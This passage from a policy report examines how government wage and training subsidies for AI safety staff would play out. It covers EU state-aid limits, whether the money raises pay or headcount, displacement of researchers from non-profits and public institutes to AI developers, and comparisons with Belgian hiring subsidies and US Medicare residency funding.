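For industrial research and experimental development, the limit rises by 15 percentage points, up to an overall maximum of 80%, if the company shares its results widely, for example through publications or open-source software. A small company that publishes its industrial research would therefore reach 80%, or €160,000 for a researcher paid €200,000. A large developer could reach 65%.

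A developer can also earn this bonus by working with a research organisation that bears at least 10% of the project's costs and has the right to publish its own results. This could encourage developers to give outside evaluators more freedom. Simply paying an evaluator to run a test does not count as collaboration, but the fee can be an eligible cost if the parties agree it on market terms.

Training aid covers employees' wages for the hours they spend in training, and the costs of trainers, travel and materials. Suppose an engineer on €104,000 a year spends ten weeks learning to test models for dangerous abilities. The engineer's wages for those weeks are €20,000, of which a government could pay €14,000 at a small company or €10,000 at a large one. The government could not pay for training that a company provides to comply with mandatory national training standards.

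Secondment aid helps small and medium-sized companies borrow experts from universities, research institutes or large companies. The expert must have a degree and at least five years of relevant experience, which can include doctoral training. They must also fill a newly created role and not replace anyone. If a university lent a safety researcher on €100,000 to a small evaluation company for a year, a government could pay €50,000. This would create a post at the small company, but the university would lose its researcher for that time.

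For most research and training aid, the company must apply before the work starts. Projects already under way are therefore excluded, but a company that has firmly decided to hire someone can still apply the day before the work begins. A tax credit doesn't need an application if its rules are objective and already in force, but the law must cap it so that no company can exceed the limit in euros. Aid from different sources counts towards the same limit. If the limit is 65% and one public body already pays 40% of a researcher's salary, another can pay only 25%.

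### Which AI employers could receive the aid

Large developers could receive research and training aid for staff in the EU. A government may require a company to have a branch in the country when it receives the aid, but may not require its headquarters to be there, so the European office of an American developer could qualify. Outside a general scheme, a large company must also show that the aid will lead to a bigger project, higher spending or faster results. The regulation does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

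Small safety companies could receive the highest rates and could also borrow staff through secondments. The Commission counts linked companies together when it assesses a company's size, so a developer couldn't get these rates by setting up a small subsidiary. Non-profit status doesn't exclude evaluators, and some would count as research organisations, which makes them suitable partners for a company that wants the collaboration bonus.

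However, the regulation bars most aid to companies "in difficulty", and these include many loss-making start-ups. A company is in difficulty if it has lost more than half of its share capital, though small and medium-sized companies less than three years old are exempt from this test. A four-year-old safety company that raised €4 million from shareholders, has no other reserves and has lost €2.5 million would count as in difficulty. A refundable credit would be especially useful to older loss-making start-ups, but this rule could prevent a government from offering them one without approval.

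A draft replacement for the regulation may soon change these rules. In Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, state-aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides explains that the draft would allow research aid for some start-ups that count as companies in difficulty, permit higher rates for small amounts of aid, and let governments treat industrial research and experimental development as a single category, "applied research". Officials would then no longer have to decide which of the two a safety project belonged to.

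The draft would also allow more generous aid for training in digital and scientific skills, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils overhaul of state aid rules to streamline competition safeguards* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt the new version before the current one expires on 31 December 2026. Until then, the present limits apply.

One of the proposed changes could make it harder to learn whether a safety subsidy works. At present, a research aid scheme with an average budget above €150 million a year loses its exemption after six months unless the Commission extends it on the basis of an evaluation plan. The draft drops this requirement, so a government with a large safety subsidy would not have to measure how many posts the subsidy had created.

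## Whether the money raises headcount or pay

In most of the examples so far, a safety post costs $500,000 however many people employers try to hire. But if few people can do the work, subsidised employers will bid for the same candidates and push up their pay. Some of the money will then go to people who would have worked in AI safety anyway.

### How pay absorbs a subsidy

The split between headcount and pay depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which employers increase their number of safety posts when a post costs them 1% less. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people able and willing to fill these posts grows when pay rises 1%.

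Let s be the rate of subsidy and x the proportional rise in pay. The subsidy cuts the cost of a post by s and the higher pay adds x back, so employers want η(s − x) more posts. The higher pay attracts εx more people. Pay stops rising when these two are equal, which for small changes gives:

rise in pay = sη ÷ (η + ε)

rise in employment = sηε ÷ (η + ε)

In the worked example, a 25% subsidy led employers to create 10% more posts at fixed pay, so η is 0.4. If ε is 0.5, pay rises by about 11%, to roughly $556,000, and employers add about 67 posts instead of 120. If ε is 2, pay rises by only 4% and employers add 100.

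A change of 25% is rather large for these formulas. An exact calculation with the same elasticities (0.4 and 0.5) gives a pay rise of nearly 14% and 79 extra posts, compared with 146 if pay stayed fixed. With either method, higher pay reduces the number of extra posts by a little under half.

The subsidy also gets more expensive, because 25% of the higher salary is about $138,900. Paying it on all 1,267 posts costs $176 million, or $2.6 million per extra post, compared with $1.375 million when pay was fixed. The employee gets about $55,600 of each $138,900, and the employer keeps $83,300.

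With a fixed baseline of 1,000 posts, the cost per extra post rises from $333,000 to $556,000. Employers must also pay the higher market rate to the 1,000 people in unsubsidized posts. Those raises cost them $56 million, more than the $37 million they receive from the government. Each employer still gains by claiming for one more post, but employers as a group lose money on the scheme.

A $50,000 cap per post limits the damage but does not eliminate it. The subsidy is then 10% of salary, pay rises by about 4%, and the number of extra posts falls from 48 to about 27.

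### What happened to researchers' wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in US data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and he argues that the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so a significant part of any extra government money ends up as higher wages. He used the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and federal research spending from 1968 to 1994 (dates from the article *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*).

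Romer (2001) reports in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If the 120 posts in the example were too high by the same margin, the true number would be 80 to 92. That range corresponds to an ε of 0.8 to 1.3 when η is 0.4, so the figure of 67 posts is somewhat lower than Goolsbee's evidence suggests.

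National data make it hard to rule out other reasons why physicists' pay rose in those years. Their big advantage, as Van Reenen (2022) explains in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, is that they capture pay rises across the whole market. Studies that compare companies usually remove anything that changed for all of them in the same year. If a subsidy raises researchers' pay throughout the market, such a study removes that rise too, and the subsidy can wrongly appear to have had little effect on pay.

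The best-known study of companies is Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* It examined a Dutch scheme that covers part of the wages of research staff, which is closer to a safety wage subsidy than American defence spending is. Lokshin and Mohnen followed Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004 and calculated how generous the scheme was to each company as the scheme's rules changed. They used instrumental variables, a method for separating the effect of the support from other reasons why companies with more support might pay higher wages.

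They estimate that the elasticity of research wages to the share of the wage that the scheme covers is 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. An elasticity of 0.2 means that pay rises by about 2% when the share rises by 10%. Taken literally, this pay rise would use up all the extra support if the share rose from 20% of the wage to 22%, but only half of it if the share rose from 40% to 44%. The portion of the extra support that goes to higher pay therefore depends on the starting share and isn't always 20%. The elasticity can't be used to predict the effect of introducing a subsidy where none existed, because the percentage increase from zero is infinite.

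In an earlier version of the study, *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (2008), Lokshin and Mohnen also found that the scheme raised research wages, after controlling for the business cycle and for differences between companies and industries. If pay rose across the market, those controls may have removed part of the rise from the estimate, as Van Reenen warns.

Newer evidence from Canada also indicates that research support raises pay. Tavakoli (2024) linked the tax records of employers and their employees and looked for a bend in the outcomes at the point where the research tax credit formula changes. Research-intensive companies spent much more on research and paid higher wages, while other companies hardly changed. *Essays on firms and workers* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis that appears to report the same study, finds that a 10% increase in the credit's expenditure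 limit raised the annual pay of highly skilled, long-serving and older employees by 1.2 to 1.9%.

A wage subsidy may raise the pay of workers it doesn't cover. *Who benefits from tax incentives?* examines a French corporate tax credit whose value depended on how much a company paid workers below a wage threshold. Half of the gain went to workers, mostly existing staff in highly skilled jobs. Low-skilled workers, nearly all of whom counted towards the credit, earned no more than before. An AI developer could similarly spend part of a subsidy for safety staff on keeping its best capability researchers.

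The French hiring credit of 2009 is the main exception, since Cahuc and colleagues found no rise in wages. But it supported low-paid jobs during a recession, when many people were looking for work. The market for experienced AI researchers is much more like the market for physicists during a defence build-up.

### How many people higher pay attracts

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, estimated the elasticity of supply directly for American inventors, using patent applications from 1970 to 2019. They divided each inventor's year among 132 research fields according to the patents the inventor applied for. They measured the reward for working in a field by the rise in a company's share price when it received a patent, adjusted for the number of inventors and the chance of success.

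When the reward in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors working in it rose by 0.14% in the same year. The response was 0.17% before 1996 and only 0.07% afterwards, and the researchers suspect that growing specialisation has made it harder to change fields. Over ten years the response was larger, between 0.12% and 0.3%, because students have time to choose another subject.

Patent values are only a rough proxy for pay. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used actual wages in research occupations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.57, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. They also cite a survey of undergraduates by Arcidiacono and co-authors, in which a 1% rise in expected earnings made students 0.74% more likely to choose an occupation.

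The table applies these figures to the 25% subsidy, with η at 0.4 throughout:

| Elasticity of supply | Where the figure comes from | Rise in pay | Extra posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fixed number of researchers | 25% | 0 |
| 0.07 | Inventors within a year, after 1995 | 21% | 18 |
| 0.14 | Inventors within a year, 1970–2019 | 19% | 31 |
| 0.3 | Inventors over ten years, highest estimate | 14% | 51 |
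| 0.5 | Worked example | 11% | 67 |
| 0.74 | Students' choice of occupation | 9% | 78 |
| 2.57 | Wages in research occupations | 3% | 104 |

The figures for inventors are probably too low for AI safety. They cover moves such as from organic chemistry to electronics, while a capability researcher who moves into safety still trains and tests language models. Even among inventors, the elasticity varied from about zero in some fields to 2.27 in electronic circuitry.

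But moving to safety work also has to pay better than staying in capability work. If developers match every raise for safety staff with one for capability staff, to keep the peace or prevent departures, the subsidy gives nobody a financial reason to switch. Pay may also matter less to these people than the work does. Romer cites research by Scott Stern, who found that scientists with PhDs accept substantially lower wages to do science. If most people who care about AI safety already work in it because they value the work, an 11% raise will bring in few others.

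How strongly employers would respond is also uncertain. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, found in data from 19 OECD countries that these incentives increase research much less at large and research-intensive companies. Tavakoli found the opposite for research-intensive companies in Canada. If employers respond more weakly, with η at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the pay rise is smaller, at 7%, and they add fewer posts, at 43.

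### Hiring researchers to keep them from rivals

A large employer has a reason to hold pay down. Suppose a developer pays each of its 100 safety staff $500,000 and must raise everyone's pay by $2,000 to attract one more person. That person costs $502,000 in salary plus $200,000 in raises for colleagues. Economists call an employer's power over wages monopsony, and it usually leads a company to hire fewer people at lower pay than it would in a competitive labor market.

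Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established companies also have a reason to do the reverse. In their model, an established company sets its researchers' pay first, and new companies then decide whether to enter the market at that pay. Each new company hires one researcher and has its own chance of inventing something that would drive the established company out of business.

Suppose a successful invention would be worth $10 million to a new company. If a researcher costs $500,000, the company enters only if its chance of success is at least 5%. If the established company hires so many researchers that pay rises to $600,000, the minimum becomes 6%, and companies with a 5.5% chance stay out. The established company pays more for its own staff but is less likely to lose its business. The paper calls this defensive hiring.

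An established company's incentive to hire defensively outweighs its wish to hold pay down when it has a valuable business to protect and employs only a small share of the relevant researchers. The authors think this describes the leading American technology companies well. Defensive hiring works best when the supply of researchers is inelastic, because each hire then raises pay by more.

They tested these predictions on American companies and industries. When established companies spent more on research, fewer new companies entered the industry over the next five years, and productivity grew more slowly. Both patterns were stronger where the short-run supply of researchers was less elastic. This fits defensive hiring, but the results are correlations, and the patterns largely disappeared with long-run elasticities.

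The authors then used their model to compare two subsidies that cost the same:

| | No subsidy | 10% subsidy for new companies | 9.8% subsidy for established companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for research over other work | 12% | 12.2% | 18.6% |
| Share of workers in research | 5.50% | 5.51% | 5.74% |
| Researchers employed by established companies | 48% | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| Yearly growth in technology | 1.30% | 1.34% | 1.28% |

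Subsidising established companies raises headcount by about 4%, but it also raises researchers' pay by about 6% relative to other workers' pay. Subsidising new companies changes where researchers work but hardly affects how many there are. Growth is higher under the subsidy for new companies because the authors assume that established companies are much worse at innovation. That may not be true of safety research that needs access to the most capable models.

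Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček (2025), in *The Bang for the Buck*, also favour newer companies, but on different evidence. Using data on listed companies, they find that a dollar of research incentives raises overall growth most when it goes to young companies rather than small ones.

Neither study covers safety staff at AI developers. Many safety researchers could also help a competitor build a better model, so a developer that hires them keeps them from its rivals, whatever work they do. A 25% wage subsidy would pay a quarter of their wages even if the developer hired them only for this reason. It would also raise the pay that a small evaluation company has to match. If only frontier developers could claim the subsidy, that company would have higher costs and no support.

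### Paying to train researchers instead

Romer proposes responding to rising pay by increasing the number of researchers. Research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so if pay doubles, a government can double its spending without getting any more research. When the total number of researchers is fixed, a company can only hire an extra one by taking them from another company, so this would happen even if companies passed every test for additional posts.

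Romer accepts that the total number of scientists and engineers can grow, but thinks American universities respond badly to demand. About 12% of white students entered university planning to study natural sciences, but only 8% graduated in them. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. Romer suspects that universities discourage students from science to avoid shifting money and staff between departments. Students also lack information about pay. When his research assistant began applications to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none told him how much its graduates earned, though most of the business schools he tried did.

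Immigration made up some of the shortfall. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering PhDs that American universities awarded each year to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Van Reenen also considers immigration the main reason the supply of researchers is not completely fixed. A country that wants its safety subsidy to create jobs could therefore make visas easier to get for the people its employers want to hire.

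Romer proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate. He would add national exams, so that universities couldn't collect the money by relabelling other degrees or making courses easier. He also proposed three-year graduate fellowships worth $20,000 a year, which students could take to any university. The government would offer the fellowships to a random selection of promising school leavers, so it could measure their effect by comparing those students with the rest.

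Van Reenen points out that training more researchers also lowers the cost of research, while subsidising employers raises it. But training alone adds fewer posts than the number of people trained. Suppose a programme adds 120 people who would take safety posts at current pay. With η at 0.4 and ε at 0.5, employers take on only about 53 more staff, and they do so because pay falls by 11%. If the government trains the 120 people and also pays the 25% subsidy, the two effects on pay cancel out and employers add all 120 posts.

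Safety pay would probably not fall by 11%, because people with these skills could take capability jobs instead. Van Reenen warns more generally that researchers may move into other work. A government that paid for machine learning degrees would mostly train people who make AI more capable, so it would have to fund training in safety specifically.

### How quickly people can enter AI safety

The number of technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, so newcomers do enter quickly. In the worked example, employers need 200 additional people next year without a subsidy. They would have to find a third more people to hire an extra 67, or 60% more to hire an extra 120. The elasticity of supply can't be inferred from past growth, because interest in AI, funding for safety and pay in the industry all changed at the same time.

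Many people want to enter AI safety and can't, according to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post. Its author describes the field as very short of talent, but has also heard countless stories of mid-career professionals who struggled to join. These are anecdotes, and the post doesn't give the number of applicants or vacancies.

The author blames fellowships, which are the main route into the field and suit people at the start of their careers. An experienced engineer would have to leave a secure job and take a large pay cut for a programme of about three months, with no guaranteed job afterwards. Higher salaries in permanent safety jobs would do little to reduce that risk. The training organisation BlueDot offers grants for people changing careers, which address the risk more directly.

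The post suggests that mid-career professionals could learn enough about AI safety from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. One reader doubted this, but thought it might be enough for someone in operations, who could learn the rest on the job. The author considers roles in communications, operations and management the hardest to fill. Few of these would count as safety jobs, so a shortage of people to fill them is weak evidence of a shortage of researchers and evaluators.

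The time needed also differs between safety posts. An experienced software engineer could probably become a useful evaluator within months, but a researcher who has to choose which problems are worth studying may need years. Pay should therefore rise less for evaluators than for senior researchers, who are the hardest to replace.

Newcomers also take up experienced researchers' time. If each recruit needed a day a week from a senior researcher in the first year, 67 recruits would take up the full working time of about 13 senior researchers. Even if a subsidy cut an employer's cost for a junior post by 25%, the post could stay empty because nobody had time to supervise the recruit. Paying senior staff more wouldn't help much in the short run, because anyone able to supervise next year must already have several years of experience.

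## Where the new recruits would come from

In the worked example, a 25% subsidy raises pay by 11% and subsidised employers add 67 safety staff. If half of them leave safety jobs at universities, public institutes and non-profits outside the scheme, and nobody replaces them, those employers lose about 33 safety staff and the field gains only about 33. A government that counted posts only at the subsidised companies would miss this loss.

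Displacement on this scale doubles the cost of each extra post. With a fixed baseline of 1,000 posts, the cost rises from $556,000 to $1.1 million. Under a volume subsidy, it rises from $2.6 million to $5.3 million.

The figure of 67 already allows for moves between subsidised employers. If Anthropic hires someone from OpenAI's safety team and OpenAI doesn't replace them, the total stays the same. The move can still cost the government money, because if OpenAI is already below its baseline, Anthropic collects a payment and OpenAI loses nothing.

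Displacement is smaller if the former employers refill their posts with people who are new to AI safety. If R is the number of recruits, m is the share who leave safety jobs outside the scheme, and f is the share of those jobs that newcomers fill, then:

net gain = R × (1 − m × (1 − f))

With R at 67 and m at 50%, the net gain is 33 if newcomers fill none of the vacated jobs and 50 if they fill half. Hiring a replacement from another safety team doesn't increase the net gain, because it leaves that team with a vacancy.

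Many of these vacancies would be hard for newcomers to fill. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026. Of these, 46% had a senior title and only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers. The count leaves out jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts without advertising.

### What the former employer loses

A university that loses a safety researcher usually loses a teacher too. If a professor who supervises five doctoral students leaves for a company, the company gains a researcher now, but the field may have fewer new ones in a few years. The professor may also have less freedom to publish. For example, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company introduced a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers.

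In return, the professor gets to work with models that no university could afford to train. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gives two examples of research that is easiest inside a company: large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and research that needs full access to the inner workings of the most capable models.

Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Staff who leave AISI for a company face a different trade-off, because AISI already gives them ample computing power and access to several developers' models before release. Someone who moves to Anthropic gets deeper access to Anthropic's models but can no longer test its rivals' models. The government also loses technical advice. In his first few days at AISI, for example, Irving worked on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises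 by AI companies.

When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside a developer. He now considers that a mistake. He thinks safety teams at developers pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups could try others that might work better. He is about to start a non-profit research organisation, so he has an interest in this argument, but he has also worked both at a developer and outside one.

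If an evaluator leaves METR for a developer, the public loses an independent tester, but the developer gains someone who can test early versions of its models and press for changes before release. In a small organisation, the person who leaves may also be the only one who knows how to run a particular test.

Recruiting engineers from another company's capability team takes nobody away from safety work. It may slow capability research for a while, although the other company will probably hire a replacement. These engineers already know how to train and test large models, so they need less preparation than most newcomers. For its alignment research posts, Anthropic asks for only some familiarity with technical safety research.

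People from outside AI, such as biologists and security engineers, also add to the number of safety staff. They gain the most from access to models because they had none before, but they take longer to become useful. Counts of AI safety posts don't include what their former employers lose, even though that loss can matter for the same dangers. A biologist who leaves a public health laboratory to test whether a model could help make a weapon may have been tracking disease outbreaks there.

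### What is known about moves between employers

The largest recent dataset, from the British firm Zeki Data, covers only companies. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. Nolan reports that of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% moved to another large AI company.

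Zeki also compared the number of people joining each company with the number leaving:

| Company | People who joined for each one who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it grew so fast from a small base. The figures Nolan reports do not separate safety staff from other researchers, and safety staff may move at a different rate. The figures also don't show how many of the new arrivals came from universities, governments or non-profits, which is needed to estimate displacement.

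A second set of figures suggests that many recruits don't stay long. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. These figures cover all staff, but if safety staff leave at similar rates, a company would have to refill many subsidised posts within two years, and might recruit from another safety employer each time.

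Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 former fellows from nine AI safety fellowships. About 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at frontier developers but not on their safety teams. Clay calls the results directional because he judged quickly, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. He also found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Still, if most trained newcomers work at non-profits, a developer with a new subsidy would probably look for recruits there.

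People also move from companies to government. AISI's technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but AISI doesn't say how many came from each. It has more than 100 technical staff, about twice the forum post's estimate of 50, so companies could hire more people from AISI than that estimate implied.

The evidence on why people move is anecdotal. Five current and former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan about large cash offers, shares in rivals that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Irving left AISI for family reasons. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up, but that does not show what a typical university safety researcher could earn.

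### The pay gap

Anthropic's London office competes directly with AISI for staff. In June 2026, Anthropic advertised an alignment research post there at £260,000 to £370,000 a year (Simplify, *Research Engineer / Scientist*). Employees also receive shares.

AISI does not give salaries on its careers page, but says there that technical staff receive a base salary, a "technical talent allowance" and a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. Suppose a researcher there has a base salary of £100,000 and an allowance of £40,000. With the pension contribution, the package is worth about £169,000. The lowest salary in Anthropic's range is £91,000 higher, before shares or any pension contribution. If a subsidy raised pay at developers by 11%, as in the worked example, the gap would grow to about £120,000.

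AISI can partly offset this gap with things many researchers value, such as access to several companies' models and freedom from commercial pressure. It can also sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. But these attractions existed before the subsidy, so they would not make up for a wider gap.

Non-profits differ in how much less they pay than the developers. METR's base pay is close to the developers', so the gap is mainly in shares. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock per employee is three times METR's highest advertised salary. A subsidy that added $55,600 to pay at a developer would make little difference to someone who could already earn far more by leaving. People who stay at METR despite that gap presumably have reasons other than pay, and most might stay after a subsidy too. Displacement may therefore be lower than half at METR and higher at organisations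 whose staff leave mainly over salary.

### A hiring subsidy in Belgium

*Long-Term Effects of Hiring Subsidies for Low-Educated Unemployed Youths* (Albanese, Cockx and Dejemeppe, 2024) examined whether a subsidy increased total employment or only changed where people worked. Belgium's Win-Win Plan cut the cost of hiring unemployed people under 26 with at most a high school diploma. The subsidy was €1,100 a month for high school dropouts and €1,000 for graduates, or 48% and 41% of their wage costs. It lasted two years for people hired in 2010 and one year for those hired in 2011.

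The researchers compared people just below the age limit with people just above it who also became unemployed in 2010. The older group could receive only smaller subsidies, usually after a longer time out of work, so the study measures the effect of a more generous subsidy rather than the effect of having any subsidy. The researchers left out people who were 25 when they became unemployed, because those people would turn 26 within the year. As a check, they also compared people aged 24 to 25 with people aged 26 to 27, before and during the scheme, and got similar results.

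The larger subsidy raised the chance of finding a private-sector job within a year by about 10 percentage points. The effect did not last for dropouts. Over seven years, graduates spent an average of 2.8 more quarters in private-sector jobs but 2.6 fewer in public-sector jobs and self-employment, so their total employment hardly changed.

The larger subsidy mostly helped these graduates leave unemployment sooner, rather than drawing them out of public jobs. Without it, some would have taken a public job or become self-employed a few years later. AISI could lose potential recruits in the same way. If a subsidy leads a promising graduate to choose Anthropic over AISI, the loss won't appear in any record of departures.

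Albanese and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy harmed older jobseekers who did not qualify. But the benefit to graduates depended on local unemployment. Near the border with Luxembourg, where well-paid jobs were plentiful, the unemployment rate among people aged 25 to 34 was 10%, compared with 20% farther away. Graduates who lived more than an hour's drive from the border gained 3.7 quarters of private-sector work. For those who lived closer, the estimated gain was 0.3 quarters, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers call the subsidy there a complete deadweight loss.

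The market for experienced safety researchers is much tighter than the one near Luxembourg, so the border result is a bad sign for a safety subsidy. The lack of harm to older jobseekers is less relevant, because employers who can choose among many unemployed people don't need to take staff from each other. The study also found no clear rise in wages, but collective agreements largely set Belgian pay scales, while AI developers can set researchers' pay themselves.

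The public jobs that the Belgian graduates did not take were mostly low-paid work for local authorities, such as construction and forestry. The private jobs offered better prospects, so the change was probably an improvement for the graduates even though total employment did not rise. A safety researcher who moves from AISI to a developer may also be better off, but a safety subsidy is meant to get more safety work done, and higher pay for the researcher doesn't achieve that.

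### Transfers inside a company

A developer can also fill a safety post with someone who already works there, which can be better than hiring from outside. If a capability engineer moves to the safety team and is not replaced, total headcount stays the same, but the company does more safety research and less capability research. If the company hires a replacement, the safety team still gains one person and capability research stays the same size.

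Anthropic made a large transfer of this kind in 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first stage of building a model) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

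The 150 engineers outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, so a company can evidently redirect far more people in a few weeks than it could recruit in that time. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Some of this could count as safety work, but much of the reliability and privacy work mainly serves Anthropic's customers.

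The transfer also shows why a recruit's former job matters. Moving product engineers delays new features but may do little to slow the development of more capable models. The researchers who left pretraining and reinforcement learning are a closer match for the capability engineer who moves to safety, but Anthropic does not say how many there were.

If all 150 engineers qualified and stayed for three months, they would do 37.5 years of work, and a subsidy of $125,000 per year of work would cost about $4.7 million. All of it would be deadweight, since Anthropic made the transfer without a subsidy. If the government instead based the subsidy on the number of posts filled on a single day, Anthropic could collect $18.75 million for the same work. Using average staff over the year would prevent this.

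A subsidy should still cover staff who make a lasting move from capabilities to safety work within the same company. If only outside hires qualified, a developer would have a reason to leave its capability engineers where they were and recruit from METR instead. But a company could also relabel someone's job as safety work without changing what they do. Reviewers could ask for evidence that the person had given up their old work, such as a new manager, different projects and no further contributions to the code that trains new models.

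### Rules that would limit displacement

A government could try to stop subsidised employers from recruiting at other safety organisations. In the worked example, half of the response to higher pay comes from people in other safety jobs and half from newcomers. If a rule removed the first group completely, the elasticity of supply would fall from 0.5 to 0.25:

| | No restriction | No recruits from other safety employers |
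|---|---|---|
| Rise in pay | 11% | 15% |
| Staff added by subsidised employers | 67 | 46 |
| Safety staff lost by other employers | 33 | 0 |
| Net gain in safety staff | 33 | 46 |
| Cost per net extra post, with a fixed baseline of 1,000 | $1.1 million | $770,000 |

The rule prevents the loss of 33 staff, but the net gain rises by only 13, because subsidised employers also end up with 21 fewer people. Those employers attract the extra 13 newcomers by offering higher pay. If they couldn't or wouldn't raise pay, the rule would keep people where they were without adding anyone to the field.

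A real rule would also be much weaker than this. The government could refuse to subsidise anyone who had worked at a public institute in the previous 12 months, but the developer could still hire them without the subsidy. The developer would lose only about 6% of the researcher's total cost, including stock. With a fixed baseline, it might lose nothing, because it could count the recruit among its unsubsidised posts and claim for someone else.

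Belgium had a comparable rule against dismissing workers and replacing them with subsidised ones. Officials examined 60,000 contracts and found only 16 breaches, so Albanese and colleagues doubted that officials could detect most breaches. A recruit's last employer is easier to check than a company's reason for dismissing someone, so enforcement may be less of a problem here than the developer's ability to do without the subsidy.

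A bar could also make it harder for public institutes to recruit. Some of AISI's senior staff came from developers, and they might have hesitated to join if doing so had made it harder to go back. A bar would also block some useful moves, such as when a researcher's project needs full access to a developer's model.

Opening the subsidy to every safety employer avoids these problems, but the subsidy has to cover existing posts as well as new ones. A non-profit evaluator with a fixed payroll budget of $15 million, for example, can employ 30 staff at $500,000 each. If market pay rises to $556,000, it can afford only 27. Keeping all 30 at the higher pay would take about $1.7 million more a year, and a subsidy only for posts above a baseline of 30 would not provide any of it.

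The forum post's count implies that about 500 technical safety staff work outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Giving each of them an extra $55,600 would cost about $28 million a year, compared with $37 million for the original subsidy with a fixed baseline. An 11% raise would cost less, because many of them earn far less than $500,000, but it would leave most of the pay gap in place. The government would have to pay universities and public institutes through grants or larger budgets instead of a tax credit. For AISI, it could raise the technical talent allowance.

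Open funding for existing posts seems better, because it helps outside employers keep people without preventing anyone from moving. A government could add secondments for researchers who need a developer's models for a particular project, although the developer might offer them a permanent job at the end.

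## What training and safety-post subsidies achieved in other sectors

A government worried that wage subsidies would only move researchers from organisations like METR or AISI to developers might prefer to subsidise training, which adds new people to the field. The United States, England and Canada have all paid employers to train people on the job, and South Korea pays part of the cost of employing workplace safety managers. The evidence on results is thin for schemes of this size. Only the English scheme had an evaluation with a proper comparison group, which found that employers would have provided most of the training anyway.

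### Hospital doctors in the United States

After medical school, American doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients in a teaching hospital while they learn. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays hospitals part of the cost of these residencies. Its direct payments go towards the training itself, including residents' salaries, while its indirect payments cover the higher cost of treating patients in a teaching hospital (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2024*).

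The direct payment to a hospital is:

funded residents × amount per resident × Medicare's share of the hospital's patient days

The number of funded residents is a three-year average and cannot exceed the hospital's cap. The amount per resident comes from the hospital's own costs in a base year, usually 1984 or 1985, raised in line with consumer prices. A hospital with 100 funded residents, an amount of $130,000 for each, and 40% of its patient days covered by Medicare would receive $5.2 million, or $52,000 per resident. The actual average was similar in the 2021 fiscal year, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, Medicare made $4.89 billion in direct payments for the equivalent of 92,232 full-time residents, or about $53,000 each.

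The indirect payments are much larger. GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, puts Medicare's total support for residency posts at about $22 billion in 2023. That is roughly $240,000 per resident if the number of funded residents was still close to the 2021 figure.

In 1997, Congress capped the number of residents that Medicare would fund at each hospital, based on how many the hospital had trained in 1996. The caps are generally permanent, but hospitals may train more residents at their own expense. In 2018, Medicare's direct payments covered 83,210 residents, while hospitals trained another 17,051 above their caps and left only 1,399 funded places empty, according to GAO. GAO's *Physician Workforce* found that 70% of hospitals trained more residents than Medicare funded.

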